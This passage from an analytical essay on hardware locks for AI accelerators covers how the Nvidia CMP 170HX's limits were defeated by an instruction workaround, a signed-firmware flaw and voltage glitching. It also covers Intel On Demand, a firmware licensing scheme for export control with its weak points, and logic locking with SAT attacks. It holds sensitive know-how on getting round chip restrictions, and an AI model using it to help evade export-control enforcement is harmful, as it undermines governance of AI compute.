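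For running AI, the limit on memory capacity probably mattered more than the slow arithmetic. Half precision, which uses 16-bit numbers and suits language models, still ran at 42 trillion operations a second. The card could also read memory very quickly, which matters most when a model generates text for one user at a time. But it couldn't hold a large model, since one with 70 billion parameters needs at least 35 GB even at four bits per weight.

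### Avoiding the slowed instruction

The single-precision throttle slowed one instruction, fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. Most numerical software relies on it heavily. *All GB/s without FLOPS* found in 2023 that a program which multiplied and added in separate steps ran at about 6.25 trillion operations a second, 16 times as fast as one using the fused instruction. Changing two lines of a fluid simulation's code made it run 3.4 times as fast, reaching 90% of an A100's speed.

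Nvidia had assumed that owners would run existing software unmodified, and many did. Standard scientific libraries contain hand-tuned routines built around the slowed instruction, and replacing it changes how results are rounded. The workaround also did not increase the 8 GB of memory or speed up the slow connections. According to the review, altering the firmware is unlikely to get past those limits, because the card accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

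### An error in signed code

The next break came in June 2026, when Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a flaw in the GA100's security processor, a small processor that enforces the card's limits. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026) explains that the flaw was in code that Nvidia had written and signed. Nvidia had assumed that its signed code was free of serious mistakes. Pry could use the flaw to take control of the security processor and override the limits set by the fuses, without breaking the signature check or opening the card.

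This became a class break when a developer released a free program that unlocked the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August that the program raised the 8 GB card to 64 GB and the 10 GB card to 40 GB. The 8 GB card gains more because it has more memory inside. Kate estimates that it has about 80 GB, compared with about 40 GB in the 10 GB card. Some reports claim that the 10 GB card can reach 80 GB as well. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an experimental setting can make that card report 80 GB, but that programs froze or failed when they tried to use more than about 40 GB.

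Several limits remained after the software unlock. The connection to the host computer got faster but was still much slower than the A100's. To get its full width, owners had to solder on small components that Nvidia had left off the circuit board. NVLink and memory error correction stayed off. Owners posting benchmarks in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, found that arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers was still locked at 44 trillion operations a second. An A100 does this arithmetic twice as fast as half-precision arithmetic, but the unlocked card did it 3.7 times more slowly than half precision.

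Owners mostly worked around the remaining limits by choosing software that didn't need the locked resource. They stored models in a four-bit format and did the arithmetic in 16 bits, which avoided the slow 8-bit circuits. They also gave each card its own group of a model's layers, so little data had to cross the slow connections between cards. When they split every layer across two cards instead, a 72-billion-parameter model read prompts less than half as fast. With the layers kept whole, eight cards ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens a second. One member of the forum had paid about $1,100 per card, so eight would cost about $8,800.

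### Which speed figures are right

Reports of the unlocked card's single-precision speed range from about 6 to 94 trillion operations a second. The card's specifications settle most of the disagreement. Tyson lists 4,480 arithmetic units, or 64 in each of the 70 active compute units. Each can do one fused multiply-add per clock cycle, which counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second:

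full speed = 4,480 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 12.6 trillion operations a second

Owners in the *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* thread measured 12.6 trillion operations per second after the software unlock, so it had removed the throttle completely. Before that, the card ran at 0.39 trillion, or one thirty-second of full speed. The calculation also explains the 6.25 trillion from 2023. A separate multiplication or addition counts as one operation instead of two, so the maximum is 6.3 trillion. Nvidia seems not to have slowed the separate instructions at all.

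King of Computer Media gives the 94 trillion figure and calls it an increase of about 31 times. But 31 times 0.39 trillion is about 12 trillion, and reaching 94 trillion would take an increase of 241 times. Even a GA100 with all 128 compute units working at this clock speed could do only about 23 trillion. The 94 trillion must be a mistake, but the 31-fold increase fits the owners' measurements. *All GB/s without FLOPS* also overstates the card's unthrottled speed, giving it as 25 trillion, because its test software counted twice as many arithmetic units as the card has.

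| | As sold | Avoiding the slowed instruction | Software unlock | Voltage glitch | Retail A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory (8 GB version) | 8 GB | 8 GB | 64 GB | 64–80 GB | 40 or 80 GB |
| Active compute units | 70 | 70 | 70 | About 120–126 | 108 |
| Single precision (trillion operations a second) | 0.39 | 6.25 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 19.5 (rated) |
| Half precision, ordinary circuits (trillion operations a second) | 42 | 42 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |

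*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn 2026), a talk at a hackers' conference in September, gives a figure of 200 trillion for the software unlock. That probably refers to the chip's tensor cores, separate circuits for the matrix multiplications that AI depends on. Nvidia rates the A100's tensor cores at 312 trillion in half precision, and 70/108 of that is about 202 trillion. Owners measured 163 trillion.

### Fuses that removed limits

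The software unlock left the unused compute units off and the last 16 GB of memory inaccessible. On 10 November 2026, Kate published an attack that recovered both. It used a voltage glitch, the same kind of fault injection that defeated the Xbox One's security, to disturb the part of the chip that reads and protects the fuses. Kate could then blow further fuses that the chip should have protected.

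On most chips, blowing more fuses would have been little use to an owner. Because a blown fuse stays blown, a careful designer makes sure that blowing one can only add restrictions. In Nvidia's design, blowing some additional fuses removed restrictions. The attack worked because two assumptions were false: that the fuse controller would work correctly when someone disturbed its power, and that an owner could gain nothing from blowing more fuses.

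Of the ten 8 GB cards that Kate examined, nine had 80 GB of working memory and one had 64 GB. Each card had about 120 to 126 working compute units, more than Nvidia enables on an A100. Ten cards from one person are a small sample, and a batch with more manufacturing defects could do much worse. Kate also got NVLink running between two cards and expects the chip's other disabled features to work, but she didn't test the video circuits or the feature that divides one chip among several users.

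This attack spreads less easily than a download because each card needs soldering and, Ernicke reports, between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts. The changes are permanent, and a mistake can destroy the card. But the equipment is cheap. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, puts the custom circuit board at $8 to $10. Others soon succeeded too. On 15 November a hobbyist reported success after nearly 15 hours of work, with help from AI coding tools, and Popular AI describes successes and failures by other owners later that month.

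At $10 each, boards for the 10,000 chips in Petrie's scenario would cost $100,000, a negligible part of the attacker's billion dollars. Machines can make the repeated attempts on many cards at once, so the main cost would be the soldering and the ruined cards. Nvidia was only protecting its prices in 2021 and presumably spent less on these limits than a government would demand for an AI lock, but the people who broke them were hobbyists and an academic.

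### "Faster than an A100"

The glitched card did 85.9 trillion half-precision operations a second in Kate's test, compared with 72.5 trillion for a retail A100. News sites repeated this as proof that a mining card could beat an A100, but *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) objects that the claim rests on a single benchmark.

The tested card's 18% lead over an A100 is plausible, because it had 124 active compute units, 15% more than the A100's 108. But the test used the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits, and Popular AI points out that tensor cores and language models need separate tests. If all the tensor cores in the extra units work, the glitched card might beat an A100 at training and at reading long prompts. It probably wouldn't write text faster for a single user, because that depends on memory speed. Kate measured a memory read speed of about 1,880 gigabytes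 a second, slightly below the 1,935 that Nvidia quotes for the 80 GB A100.

A large AI system also needs many chips that exchange data quickly, and the modified card is at a clearer disadvantage there. Popular AI warns that even after the memory is usable, getting NVLink or the A100's full connection speed to the host can take more work on the circuit board and more software. That may not matter much to someone who wants to run one open-weight model at home, but it would matter a great deal to a company building a training cluster.

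### What the unlocks did to prices

Ethereum's switch away from mining made the cards nearly worthless. *All GB/s without FLOPS* reported second-hand prices of $400 to $500 in China in 2023. Forum members remember prices of $150 to $200 just before the software unlock, and one saw $600 on the day it became public. Sellers later told some buyers who had ordered at $500 or $600 to pay double or lose the order. By early August, *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026) reported that prices had risen about tenfold, and King of Computer Media found eBay listings of around $1,500. Cards in China were still selling for 3,000 to 4,000 yuan, roughly a third of the eBay price.

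In November, Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* put the mining card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000. The gap suggests that buyers saw the mining card as a risky purchase. They couldn't know how much of its memory would work, whether the seller had already damaged it, or how long it would last once unlocked, and Nvidia would not help them if the card failed.

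The price rise also shows why a lock is hard to repair on hardware already sold. Nvidia can correct its signed code for future products and updates, but the owner of an unlocked card worth $2,500 has no reason to install a correction that would lower its value back to $200. No update can fix the weakness behind the voltage glitch, because it is in the silicon.

### Present and absent silicon

All three attacks recovered abilities that the card physically had, but none could add circuits. An unlocked CMP 170HX still can't calculate directly in the 8-bit floating-point format that newer AI chips use, because its GA100 chip has no circuits for it. Software can't turn an ordinary 8 GB gaming card into a 64 GB one, because the card has no hidden memory. Unlocking can't repair faulty parts either, which is probably why one of Kate's ten cards stopped at 64 GB. Parts missing from the circuit board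 are easier to replace, and owners soldered on the components that Nvidia had left out.

This matters for the slower accelerators that Nvidia has made for China to comply with American export controls. The first, the A800 and H800, were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. After the rules tightened in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which it rates at 148 trillion half-precision operations a second on its tensor cores, about 15% of the H200's 989 trillion. If the H20 is still physically capable of the higher speed, someone who found a suitable flaw could make it more than six times as fast at AI arithmetic after it had passed through customs as a legal export.

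Nvidia hasn't explained how it produces the difference. Fuses are a reasonable guess, since designing a separate chip is expensive and Nvidia had already made almost 20 products from one chip, the GA100. The H20's specifications list 78 active compute units, 59% of the H200's 132, so switching off units can't alone account for a cut to 15%. Each remaining unit must do AI arithmetic at about a quarter of the normal rate. Nvidia could have used a throttle like the one on the CMP 170HX, or left out some of the circuits.

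Taking an H20 apart and photographing the silicon could show whether it has the same circuits as an H200, but not whether an owner could turn the disabled ones back on. The H20 is a generation newer than the GA100 and may not have the same flaws, and some of its inactive units may be faulty. A government that wants certainty could require chipmakers to leave the circuits out of export chips. Those chips would be more expensive to develop, but no unlock could restore the missing speed. A capability lock can't use this protection because an authorised party must be able to restore the chip's full speed, which means the circuits have to be there and an attacker could use them too.

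## Licences that a chip must renew to keep running

A licence lets an approved owner unlock a chip, whereas Nvidia gave owners of the CMP 170HX no legitimate way to recover the card's missing memory. Intel sold server processors with licence-based locks until it apparently abandoned the idea in 2025. By then, researchers had worked out how AI accelerators could use licences that expire.

### Intel On Demand

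Intel sold some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors with working circuits switched off. Most of these circuits sped up particular jobs, such as compressing and encrypting data, moving it around memory or searching databases. Customers could also unlock Software Guard Extensions, a sealed-off area for sensitive programs, and, on fifth-generation chips, a feature for managing groups of storage drives. They could either pay once to activate a function permanently, at the factory or later, or pay for what they used through a server supplier such as HPE or Lenovo.

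To activate a function, the customer loaded two files into permanent memory on the processor, a certificate and the licence for that function. The processor used the certificate to check that the licence was genuine, then changed its own configuration. The function came on after a full restart.

The processor also kept a usage record, which, according to documentation from Intel (2022), contained the processor's serial number, a counter for each function and a reference counter that only went up while the processor had power. By default the reference counter counted seconds, and at 32 bits it would take 136 years to reach its limit. The processor could also sign a summary of its licences and usage for an outside party to check. Intel had put a licence, a meter, a gate and a form of attestation into an ordinary commercial chip, although the gate covered only optional extras and the one-time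 licences never expired.

TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public repository on 10 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel also removed most of the documents about it from its website. Customers had complained about paying extra for circuits already inside a processor they had bought, and it is unclear how many bought a licence. Intel was also restructuring and cutting costs at the time, and Tom's Hardware connects this with a wider wave of archived projects.

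None of these reports mentions anyone breaking the lock, so the failure looks commercial. The lack of reported breaks is only weak evidence that the lock was strong, because few attackers would go to much trouble for faster data compression. The memory limit on the CMP 170HX also held for about five years before anyone broke it. A government could avoid Intel's commercial problem by making AI licences free and compulsory, but customers might still object to buying a chip that somebody else can turn off.

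### What an unlicensed chip could still do

In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed offline licensing for AI accelerators. A chip that reached a forbidden buyer would stop receiving licences, and they wanted this safeguard to let American companies sell chips that export controls would otherwise block. CNAS made a similar proposal that month, under the name "operating licenses".

Ansari writes that the RAND scheme cuts an accelerator to 1% of its computing performance when its licence runs out. Ansari compares this with Intel On Demand and calls that product commercially viable, although Intel had archived it five months earlier.

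Slowing unlicensed chips to 1% of full speed would restrict training almost as much as shutting them down, because an owner would need a hundred of them to do the work of one licensed chip. The effect on running a finished model depends on what the throttle slows. At full speed, an H200 can do about 206 operations for each byte it reads from memory. If a throttle cut only the arithmetic to 1%, the chip could still do about two operations per byte, and writing text for a single user needs only about one. On this rough estimate, an unlicensed H200 could keep writing text for one user at nearly full speed. To restrict inference as well, the throttle would have to limit memory transfers or stop the chip completely. O'Gara and colleagues' description of licensing leaves both options open.

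### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, chose a complete stop. The aim was the simplest scheme that could reach accelerators already in use, through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of the chip it is for and the licence's own serial number. The regulator signs the file. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

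1. It looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device number matches its own, that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used, and that the allowance is a sensible amount.
3. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key. This key is part of the firmware, so an owner can't replace it without invalidating the chipmaker's signature on the firmware.
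4. If no licence passes, it reports an error and does no computing until it gets a valid one.
5. If a licence passes, it records the serial number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The order of recording and crediting matters because the owner controls the power supply. If the chip credited the allowance first, an owner could try to cut the power before the chip recorded the licence as used. Petrie's design records the licence first, so the owner loses a licence if the power is cut between the two steps.

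Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.41 GHz, the clock speed of an A100, it would last just over eight days:

10^15 ÷ (1.41 × 10^9 cycles a second × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 8.2 days

NVIDIA (2024) lists a base speed of 1,080 MHz and a top speed of 1,785 MHz for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 for running large language models. The same licence would last 10.7 days at the base speed and 6.5 days at the top speed.

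A large training run would need many such licences. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion half-precision operations a second, so one licence covers about 2.2 × 10^20 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. To reach that figure, 10,000 A100s running at that peak rate would each need about 45 licences over roughly a year. The regulator would have about 45 chances to stop the run, and more in practice because real clusters run below their peak rate.

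### Clock cycles as a measure of work

Petrie chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, which makes regulations easier to write. The scheme also doesn't need to recognise what the chip is doing, so Petrie expected it to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter, and disguising the work, as miners did, would not defeat it.

However, some owners can get more work out of each clock cycle than others. Ma and colleagues in Erlangen found that an H200 can generate text almost as fast with its core clock at 780 MHz as at 1,980 MHz. If the meter counted core clock cycles, the slower setting would stretch the example licence from 5.8 days to 14.8, and the owner would get about two and a half times as much text from it. Training benefits much less from the slower setting, because heavy arithmetic slows down with the clock.

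Kulp and colleagues list other quantities a meter could count, including arithmetic operations, energy used, and data moved to and from memory. Memory traffic would be a more accurate measure of how much text a model writes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, which suits rules about the size of training runs but would undercount inference. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several quantities at once, partly because regulators may later need to limit different ones.

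### One flawed version is enough

The licence check is part of the firmware, so an owner who could load different firmware would avoid the check. Secure boot blocks firmware that the chipmaker didn't sign. But the chipmaker also signed every version it released before adding the licence check, and an owner could try to load one of those older versions.

Rollback protection defends against this by storing on the chip the lowest firmware version it may load, a number that can be raised but never lowered. A chipmaker can raise this minimum on new accelerators at the factory. On accelerators already sold, the owner has to install the new firmware and raise the minimum, and Petrie wants the chip to prove through attestation that this has happened. Governments could require the update by law, or chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These incentives would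 have little effect on someone with smuggled accelerators, who can't expect warranty service.

The ratchet doesn't protect against mistakes in newer firmware. Suppose a chipmaker introduces licensing in version 20, releases version 23 with a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, and fixes the flaw in version 24. A chip with its ratchet at 20 will still load version 23, because the signature is genuine and the version is high enough. An owner running version 20 could even install version 23 to exploit the flaw.

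A regulator could normally press such an owner to update by refusing to renew a licence until the chip proved that it had the latest firmware, but a chip running version 23 no longer needs licences. The correction therefore protects only chips whose ratchets reach 24 before their owners learn how to use the flaw. Every other chip of that model could stay unlocked for as long as it works, which makes one bad release a class break.

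Pry's attack on the GA100 exploited a mistake of this kind in code that Nvidia had signed. Petrie recommends testing every release thoroughly, using outside reviewers and rewarding people who report flaws privately. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest mathematically proving that the most important parts of the code are correct. This would be easier for a small licence checker than for an accelerator's entire firmware, but a flaw elsewhere in the firmware could still give an attacker control of the checker.

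### Running out of fuses

A chip must keep a record of which licences it has used, even when it has no power. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use a licence and then restore the copy to use the licence again. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old record would also have a genuine signature.

Petrie's preferred solution is to record used licences in spare fuses, like the firmware ratchet. But fuses are an inefficient way to count, because a normal binary counter has to reset some digits to zero as it goes up, and a blown fuse can't be reset. The simplest alternative is to blow one fuse for each licence. O'Gara and colleagues think this is probably practical only for rare events, such as licence activations.

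Petrie guesses that an accelerator might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With one bit per licence, that would allow the following:

| Spare fuse bits | How long eight-day licences would last | Licence length needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 days | 183 days |
| 50 | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 100 | 2.2 years | 18 days |
| 300 | 6.7 years | 6 days |

These figures assume that the chip never restarts. In Petrie's basic design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, so every restart uses up another fuse. If a chip with 100 spare fuses restarted once a week, it would run out of them in less than two years, however long its licences lasted.

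Longer licences use fewer fuses, but the lock then takes longer to stop a chip. A chip with 50 spare fuse bits and a five-year life could run for another 37 days after the regulator decided to stop it, if it had just started a new licence.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to count without fuses. The chip keeps a running total in fast memory and copies it to protected flash memory only about once an hour, to avoid wearing out the flash. If the power fails, a capacitor supplies enough energy to save the latest total. Accelerators would need extra parts for this, which a firmware update can't add.

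Petrie's fallback needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a new nonce for the regulator to sign, as Petrie's later security blocks do. But the owner must then contact the regulator after every restart, so a failure at the regulator's end could leave accelerators idle after an ordinary power cut.

### Copied identities, false meters and saved licences

If thousands of chips had the same identity number, one licence would work on all of them. Each chip therefore needs a unique number that its owner can read to request licences but can't change. Fuses are an obvious place to store it, but they protect an identity number less well than they protect a licence counter. Blowing extra fuses in a counter only uses up licences, but in an identity number it could produce a different number. Kate's attack on the CMP 170HX suggests that this weakness can be exploited in practice.

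An owner could also tamper with the meter so that it undercounts. Petrie proposes that the chip take several readings, for example from different hardware clocks, and compare them. The owner would have to lose something after a mismatch, such as the rest of the current licence, or an attacker could keep trying. But honest owners would face the same penalty when a reading was wrong by accident. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have almost three a day. Training jobs often need all their chips to work in step, so one halted chip can hold up the rest.

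Even an accurate meter is no use if the firmware doesn't read it. Petrie suggests tying the check to operations that the chip has to perform often and that an owner would find hard to disable. Petrie offers no general defence against disabling the halt itself, because that depends on how the chipmaker builds the halt. A firmware-controlled halt is also exposed to the kind of fault injection that disrupted start-up code on the Xbox One.

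Owners who expect a regulator to stop issuing licences might save them up. Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so the regulator would ask for signed proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before issuing more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock to the chip so that licences could expire on a fixed date. The clock would have to keep running when the chip was off and resist attempts to slow it by changing its temperature or power supply.

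*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls offline licensing "a controllable pause button". But the pause begins only when a chip uses up its allowance, and the regulator can't take back licences it has already issued. Petrie wants chips to be able to store several licences so that approved owners aren't interrupted. A chip with four of the example licences could keep running for about a month after the regulator stopped issuing licences.

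### What the H100 can support

Petrie's scheme needs a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks older versions and has permanent memory that the owner can't alter. NVIDIA lists secure boot, rollback protection and remote attestation among the H100 NVL's features. Rollback protection requires secure storage for the minimum version number, so Petrie concluded that the H100 probably has everything the scheme needs.

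Later documents support part of this. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe an identity key that Nvidia fuses into each chip and a start-up check that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also warns customers who use the secure mode that Nvidia doesn't support going back from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on H100-generation systems. The reason could be the ratchet that blocks older firmware, but the warning doesn't give a reason.

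Petrie couldn't determine how much protected memory is free to record used licences. That amount determines whether the fuse method would last for years or only months. It was also unclear whether the chip's attestation report includes the position of the ratchet. If it doesn't, a regulator could confirm which firmware a chip was running but not whether its owner could later go back to an older version.

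It is also uncertain whether a licence meter could work in the H100's full secure mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the chip disables its performance counters in this mode, because the readings could reveal what a customer's program is doing. Nvidia's firmware would need to keep a private count for the meter. Petrie's choice to count clock cycles has another advantage here, because they would reveal less than most other measures.

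Physical attacks are the most serious problem for a lock that has to work against the owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks in the threats that the secure mode should resist, but exclude sophisticated ones. Nvidia says it added countermeasures against fault injection during the Turing and Ampere generations, before the H100. Yet a $10 circuit board was enough to glitch the fuse controller of the GA100, an Ampere chip. Nvidia may have protected other parts of the chip better, or improved the protection in the H100, but its description of the countermeasures is too general to tell.

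### From design to working firmware

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six, with deployment possible within a year. In April 2026 Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as having no working prototype, but rated licences that build on security features already in commercial chips as near-term, as long as they don't have to withstand determined attackers with physical access.

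The delay doesn't show that Petrie's estimate of the engineering was wrong. An H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so outside researchers can't install and test their own version. They could build a model of the scheme on other hardware, but that wouldn't reveal how many spare fuses an H100 has or whether its firmware can halt the chip reliably. Finding out would require Nvidia's cooperation. Petrie thought chipmakers might cooperate if licensing let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

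Firmware licensing could be useful even if some owners defeated it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends regular authorisation, alongside export controls and inspections, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Petrie expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years and to use the same licence files. But only new chips would have the hardware, so chips already in data centres could get a licence check only through firmware.

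## Locks built into the circuit

A single firmware flaw can let an owner skip a licence check, so the maker of a new accelerator might prefer to build the lock into the circuits that do the computing. Logic locking, which dates from 2008, makes a chip compute wrongly unless it holds a secret key. In 2025, Petrie proposed security blocks, which stop doing an essential job unless they have recently received a licence. Researchers have spent more than a decade breaking logic locks, and some of their results also suggest where security blocks might fail.

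### Key-controlled gates

Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and a dishonest foundry could make extra copies to sell. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed a defence in *EPIC* (2008). The designer adds extra inputs to the circuit, called key inputs, and extra gates that depend on them. After manufacture, the designer loads the correct key into a protected memory on each chip. The foundry never learns the key, so its extra copies give wrong answers.

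The added gates are often XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. If one input is a key bit, a 0 leaves the other input unchanged and a 1 inverts it. An XNOR gate does the reverse. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) shows a small circuit with one gate of each kind, whose correct key is 0 and 1. An attacker could read that key from the types of gate, so designers also add inverters elsewhere to hide the connection. This doesn't always work, because machine-learning programs can make educated guesses about a key from the circuit's structure, according to *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025).

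A circuit with two inputs, a and b, and two key bits shows how a lock works and how it fails:

y = (a XOR k1) AND (b XOR k2)

The correct key is 00, which turns the circuit into a plain AND gate. The table gives the output for every input and key.

| Input a, b | Key 00 (correct) | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
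| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an attacker has the circuit diagram and a working chip. The attacker sets a and b to 1, and the chip returns 1. Only key 00 produces that output, so one query eliminates the other three keys. Any other input would have eliminated only one wrong key, and an attacker who chose badly would have needed three queries.

### The satisfiability attack

A lock with 128 key bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, far too many to try. But an attacker who can find informative inputs may eliminate a large share of the keys with each query. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, found such inputs with a satisfiability (SAT) solver. A SAT solver takes a list of true-or-false conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist.

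The attack needs a working chip, which anyone may be able to buy, and the chip's netlist, a list of its gates and connections. The foundry already has the netlist, and a capable owner can reconstruct it by taking a chip apart. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, describe the steps:

1. The solver looks for an input to which two possible keys give different outputs.
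2. The attacker gives that input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The solver adds this result to its conditions, which eliminates every key that gives a different output.
4. The process repeats until the solver proves that no remaining keys disagree on any input. Any key that is left will unlock the chip.

Subramanyan and colleagues tested six published kinds of lock and found all of them vulnerable. They unlocked 418 of 441 circuits, or 95%. When the full attack failed, a second algorithm could recover part of the key. In a blog post, *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, Subramanyan adds that the attack succeeded even against designs that used 50% extra chip area for the lock. He says the locks were weak because a proven cipher would take up too much of the chip, so researchers had invented simpler schemes.

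Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, measures how quickly a lock loses strength by counting the keys that remain possible after each query. The base-2 logarithm of that count gives the effective key length in bits. In the example above, the length falls from two bits to zero after one query. For all 70 locked circuits that Thornton analyzed from a public benchmark collection, the effective length was shorter than the advertised one. This alone doesn't mean an attacker could open all 70, because eliminating even one key shortens the effective length slightly. The measure is more useful for comparing locks, since two locks with 128-bit keys may lose bits at very different rates.

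### Defences that eliminate one key at a time

In 2016, researchers responded with two schemes, SARLock and Anti-SAT. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) explains that both rely on functions that react to a single input. Each wrong key gives a wrong output for only one input or a few, so each query rules out very few keys. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) lists TTLock and CAC as later schemes that also limit the attack to ruling out one key per query. At that rate, attacking a 64-bit key could take 1.8 × 10^19 queries, or more than half a million years at a million queries a second.

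The drawback is that a chip with the wrong key works almost perfectly. A multiplier that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. If a wrong key makes the chip give a wrong answer for only one of them, a chip doing a billion random multiplications a second would make a mistake about once every 585 years. A dishonest foundry could load almost any key and sell the chip.

Designers therefore combined SARLock with older locks that cause frequent errors, but Shen and Zhou defeated these combinations too (*Double DIP*, 2017). Another attack, AppSAT, stops once it finds a key with an error rate below a chosen target (*Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, 2026). Both attacks rely on the attacker not needing a perfect chip.

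Other attacks work without finding the key. Anti-SAT's added circuitry produces signals unusually skewed toward 0 or 1, so an attacker can find and remove it from the design. A bypass attack leaves the lock in place and adds a small circuit to correct the few wrong outputs the lock causes. A foundry can make either change before manufacture, but an owner would have to alter a finished chip.

Liu and colleagues proved that every logic lock has a trade-off between frequent errors and resistance to queries. The proof amounts to counting the errors in a table like the one above, first by column and then by row. Each wrong key's column has errors on two of the four inputs, an average of one half. In the rows, the input 1, 1 exposes all three wrong keys and each other input exposes one of the three, which also averages one half. The two averages always match because both are calculated from the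 same errors.

If an average query exposes a share γ of the wrong keys, the attack needs at least 1/γ queries on average:

expected queries ≥ 1 ÷ γ

For the small circuit, the rule gives a minimum of 2 queries, and an attacker who picks among the useful inputs at random needs 2.25 on average. The rule assumes an average choice of inputs, so a lucky or skilful attacker can need fewer, as when the single query a = b = 1 was enough. If a lock's wrong keys cause errors on one input in a thousand, the lock is guaranteed to withstand only about a thousand queries, and a guarantee of a billion queries requires an error rate of about one in a billion.

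### Neural networks tolerate mistakes

Rare errors may ruin an encryption program because one wrong bit spoils the result, but a neural network often gives the same answer after a few faulty multiplications. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulating an 80386, an old Intel processor, with a lock on its multiplier. The lock used stripped-functionality logic locking, which lets the designer choose how often a wrong key causes errors. They ran nine general programs and five image-recognition tests on the simulated processor. When errors were frequent enough to visibly reduce the accuracy of the most tolerant neural networks, the lock could withstand only about 1,000 queries, which take minutes.

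The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use logic locking as a capability lock on AI chips, although image-recognition networks on a simulated 1980s processor are very different from a language model on an H100. An owner who found an approximate key could leave a few errors uncorrected and lose little.

Their answer, Strong Anti-SAT, concentrates the errors on inputs that matter most to the programs a chip will run. The designer picks m of these critical inputs, and every wrong key errs on at least one of them. If the circuit has n input bits and the attacker picks useful inputs at random, the expected number of queries is:

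(2^n + m) ÷ 2

With 32 input bits and 16 critical inputs, that comes to about 2.1 billion queries. But an attacker who knew the critical inputs would need at most 16, because together those inputs expose every wrong key. The lock's circuitry has to treat the critical inputs differently from other inputs, and the attacker has the netlist, so the attacker may be able to find them. The designer also has to know in advance which inputs matter, which is harder for an accelerator because it will run models that nobody has trained yet.

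### Locks made for neural-network accelerators

Some researchers have tried to lock a model and its accelerator together. The best-known early scheme, Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), trains a model using a secret key stored in the hardware. Each key bit controls whether the chip flips the sign of a particular neuron's value. An accelerator without the key flips the wrong signs and should produce nonsense.

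*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the scheme on four language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and found only slight damage in most configurations. Large models can tolerate a lot of damage. Earlier research cited in *LLA* found that removing a quarter of the layers of Llama 2 13B reduced its performance only slightly. But suppressing just six unusually large values in Llama-7B did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

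Li and colleagues therefore aimed their own lock, LLA, at the neurons that produce these large values. They arrange the neurons in groups of 16, and key-controlled switches in the accelerator put each group's values in the right order. The wrong key leaves the values shuffled, which made all four models unusable. LLA also mixes the values mathematically beforehand so that each one matters about equally. Otherwise an attacker could restore most of the model's performance by finding the right positions for a few important neurons.

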